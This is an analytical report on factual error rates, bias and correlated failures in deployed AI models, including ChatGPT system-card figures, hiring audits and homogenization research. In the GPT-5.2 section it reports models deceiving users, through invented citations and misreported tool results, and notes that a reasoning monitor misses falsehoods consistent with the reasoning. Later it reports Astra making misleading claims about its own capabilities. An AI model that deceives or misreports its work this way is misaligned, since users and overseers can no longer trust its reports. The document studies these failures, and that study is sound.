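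The EBU and BBC described the problem as systemic and not tied to any one assistant, but their figures support this less well for sourcing. They report that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with under 25% for every other assistant. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three must have averaged about 17% to produce the overall figure of 31%. Much of the sourcing problem therefore came from Gemini, which suggests that Google could have fixed a good part of it.

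Journalists can judge well whether an answer misreports their own organization's work. They also have a stake in the result, since the assistants compete with them for readers and the EBU was pressing regulators to act. The study covered only news, where facts change quickly, so its rates may not apply to questions about cooking or history. Developers have since updated all four products. The EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, and a repeat with the same method would give much better evidence than a single round about whether newer assistants are more accurate.

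### OpenAI's measurements on ChatGPT conversations

Developers, unlike outsiders, can see what users ask. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web access, and used another model to find factual errors in the answers. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

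| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

GPT-5 with reasoning made far fewer errors than o3, the reasoning model it replaced. It still gave nearly as many correct claims, so it evidently did not lower its error rate just by saying less. The other version of GPT-5 was a smaller improvement over GPT-4o, and its responses contained 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o's.

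Even at the best rate in the table, someone who asks ten such questions in a day would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one response with a major error, if the errors are independent.

The grading adds uncertainty, because people who checked the grading model's verdicts agreed with 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. Even so, disagreement on 25% of claims is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. The comparison between models is more reliable than the exact rates, provided the grader makes similar mistakes with each model.

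### One model, several error rates

The same version of GPT-5 has very different error rates on other tests. The figures below come from OpenAI's system card and its charts, including *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Test of GPT-5 with reasoning | Web access | What OpenAI counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | No | Questions | 40% |
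| FActScore, biographies | No | Claims | 3.7% |
| FActScore, biographies | Yes | Claims | 1.0% |
| Prompts like those in ChatGPT | Yes | Claims | 4.5% |
| Prompts like those in ChatGPT | Yes | Responses with a major error | 4.8% |

Question difficulty probably explains most of the gap between error rates on SimpleQA and in ordinary use. For example, if 95% of the questions people ask are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and the other 5% are as hard as SimpleQA's, with an error rate of 40%, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%. The same model would have an error rate of 40% on a benchmark made only of the hard questions.

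Web access also affects the error rate, as the two rows for biographies show, and so does the unit of counting. When errors are counted per claim, the many easy claims in a long response lower the rate, whereas a SimpleQA answer consists of the one fact the question asks for.

The 4.8% figure counts only responses with an error that the grader called major. GPT-5's responses averaged about 7.5 claims, and 4.5% of those claims had an error of some kind. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower.

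A model can make more errors in ordinary use than on a benchmark. GPT-5, for example, made slightly more errors in ChatGPT-like conversations with web access than in biographies written without it, perhaps because the web has so much text about notable people.

GPT-5.2's error rates differed even more between tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, when the model could browse the web, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five subject areas, including law. On Fan and colleagues' harder questions, and under their stricter scoring, its error rate for law was 35.6% even with search. Lawyers should expect a rate closer to OpenAI's figure for routine questions and closer to Fan and colleagues' for obscure points.

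### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also tested early versions of GPT-5.2 on real user traffic before release, using another model to check their reasoning for signs of deception. Deception included inventing facts or citations and misreporting what a tool had returned. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was deceptive 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. This kind of monitoring looks for conflicts between the reasoning and the answer, so it would tend to miss false statements that are consistent with the reasoning.

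In the same system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 did much worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.1, on a test that asked questions about charts but left out the images. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 answered anyway 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With looser instructions, the figures were 54% and 34.1%. OpenAI attributes the result to the model following the format instructions instead of abstaining. The overall hallucination rate in real traffic can therefore fall while one kind of hallucination becomes much more common, especially if few users forget to attach an image.

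Error rates are much safer to compare within one system card than between cards. According to AIgazine, a news site, charts in the GPT-5.2 card show that GPT-5 with reasoning got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. Four months earlier, the figures for the same model were 4.5% and 4.8%. OpenAI warns that it compares against the latest version of each older model, but an update alone would be unlikely to cut the first figure by three quarters and raise the second by half. The prompts or the grading probably changed as well.

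OpenAI later gave more prominence to conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors on these than GPT-5.5, and that larger models tended to be more accurate than smaller ones. It found a larger improvement with GPT-6 Astra, which was also significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the exact error a user had reported. These conversations are useful for finding known weaknesses, but they include only mistakes that users noticed, so they miss false answers that users believed.

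Other announcements give only relative improvements. FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, for example, reports a reduction on high-stakes prompts but not the rates before and after. A halving could take the rate from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, which would leave a patient or an investor with very different risks.

The 4.2% figure that has circulated as Astra's hallucination rate probably measures misleading claims the model makes about its own capabilities, rather than errors about the world. OpenAI (2026) listed it in the launch announcement as the result of an "internal hallucination benchmark", beside 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark appears under the heading of alignment, where OpenAI describes a test for such claims. OpenAI also states that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to make them, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to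 4.2.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed the published rate from 4.2% to 2% within hours, then changed it back. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and setup. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details of the benchmark, not even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of a 2-point difference could be chance.

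### Bias in conversations and decisions

Bias in deployed systems is harder to count than false statements because each user sees only one answer. A woman whom a chatbot advises to ask for a low salary cannot see what it would have told a man. To detect this, someone has to send the same request twice, changing only the details about the person.

OpenAI's fairness test checks whether a model responds differently depending on the user's name. A user says "Hi, I'm Brian" or "Hi, I'm Ashley" and then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. GPT-4o compares the responses and rates whether they differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. The reported score was 0.0128 for GPT-5.1 and 0.00997 for GPT-5.2, or about 1%.

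OpenAI estimated that 1% by dividing GPT-5.2's measured score, about 10%, by ten. The test contains over 600 prompts chosen because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had often given biased responses to them, and OpenAI considers them about ten times as likely to reveal bias as ordinary requests. Even if that factor is right for GPT-4o-mini, it may be wrong for GPT-5.2, whose remaining biases could appear on different requests. The test also covers only names associated with men or women, so it doesn't measure bias involving race, age or disability.

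Audits using matched résumés give better evidence about decisions. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the largest racial gap in a newer model was 3 percentage points in favour of Black-sounding names. If an employer used that model to screen 10,000 applicants from each group, about 300 more people with Black-sounding names would get a callback. The gap is modest for any one applicant, but it would affect many decisions if many employers used the same model. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12% in the same direction once they added realistic company details. These gaps favour a group that has historically faced discrimination in hiring, and they would be unfair to applicants who lose interviews because of their names.

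These audits approximate real hiring but don't observe it, because the researchers sent résumés to models rather than employers. An employer's software may remove names, add its own instructions or rank candidates before a recruiter reads anything, and the recruiter may overrule the software. An employer would have to run a matched test on its complete system to learn whether the system is fair.

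### Do shared components fail the same people?

The Stanford report warned that applications built on one model would share its faults. A year later, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested a version of that warning, the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that if decision-makers share training data or models, the same people will more often get bad outcomes from all of them. The paper calls this pattern outcome homogenization.

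To measure it, one divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently:

homogenization = P(all systems fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ),

where f₁ is the failure rate of the first system, and so on for k systems. A value of 1 means that the failures overlap only as much as chance would produce.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to three employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10% of them.

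| | Independent systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 300 | 300 |
| People rejected at least once | 271 | 100 |
| People rejected by all three | 1 | 100 |
| Homogenization | 1 | 100 |

The software makes the same number of mistakes in both columns. With independent systems, more people are rejected at least once, but almost all of them pass at another employer. With a shared system, every employer rejects the same 100 qualified people. An ordinary audit of any one employer would find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

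The value can exceed 1 even when the systems share nothing. Suppose every system wrongly rejects 18% of the half of applicants with unusual résumés and 2% of the other half, so the average is still 10%. If the three systems make independent errors within each half, all three will reject about 2.9 people in 1,000, which gives a value of 2.9. Researchers therefore need to compare systems that share a component with similar systems that do not.

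The highest possible value also depends on the error rate. Three identical systems that each fail 10% of people score 100, but three that each fail 50% score 4. Accurate systems can therefore look more homogeneous than inaccurate ones, even when the systems in each set are identical.

Bommasani found that sharing training data reliably increased homogenization on standard algorithmic fairness datasets. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, which matters because most bias tests compare groups. If the 100 people rejected in the example were 50 men and 50 women, a comparison by gender would show no problem, even though all 100 would have no offer.

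The results for shared foundation models were mixed. For both image and language models, homogenization depended significantly on how developers had adapted the model. This fits Steed and colleagues' occupation experiment, in which fine-tuning data had a strong influence. Two companies that fine-tune the same model on their own large datasets may make different errors. But the tests of shared models predate ChatGPT. Companies that only prompt the same finished chatbot share much more than the tested applications did, so their errors may overlap more.

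### Why a more accurate shared system can still do harm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when decision-makers such as employers all adopt the same algorithm, their decisions as a group can get worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone than the method it replaced.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one person, in turn, from three candidates, only one of whom is good at the job. A shared algorithm ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The first firm hires the algorithm's top choice and the second hires the next on the list, so one of them hires the good candidate 80% of the time.

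Now suppose each firm uses its own recruiter instead. Each recruiter is slightly worse, ranking the good candidate first 55% of the time and second or third 22.5% of the time each. When the first firm misses the good candidate, the second firm's recruiter independently judges the remaining two and picks the good one about 66% of the time. The overall chance that the good candidate is hired is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.66, or about 85%.

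The recruiters do better together because the second one can correct the first one's mistake. When the algorithm is wrong about its top choice, its second choice is the good candidate only half the time. This loss can occur without a sudden failure or biased data. Its size in practice depends on how much better the shared algorithm is than the recruiters, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would beat them even if both firms used it.

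### Different models with the same errors

Companies could try to avoid these problems by choosing models from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much such models differ by comparing the errors of more than 350 models. For each pair, they measured how often the two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

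On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models that pick wrong answers at random will agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

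Some of this agreement has innocent explanations. One wrong option may be far more tempting than the others, and people would choose it too. If the answer key contains a mistake, good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong, and this would affect the most accurate models most. Neither explanation helps a user who takes a second chatbot's agreement with the first as proof.

Models from different developers can also share a social bias. In Born and colleagues' salary study, models from several companies all recommended higher pay for men, so a woman who consulted a second one would probably have received another low figure. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the newer models that showed a racial gap all showed it in the same direction. An applicant disadvantaged by one employer's model might therefore face a similar disadvantage at another employer, even one that uses a competing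 developer's model.

The Stanford report's prediction has held best for shared training data and only partly for shared foundation models, where adaptation can make the errors diverge. The prediction was also too narrow, because it attributed the danger to many applications being built on one model. Competing developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods, so separate models may also share many faults. The hospital in the report's example, which uses one application to draft prescriptions and another to check them, would be right to buy the two from different companies, but it should still expect the checker to miss more of the drafter's errors than it would if the two made mistakes independently.
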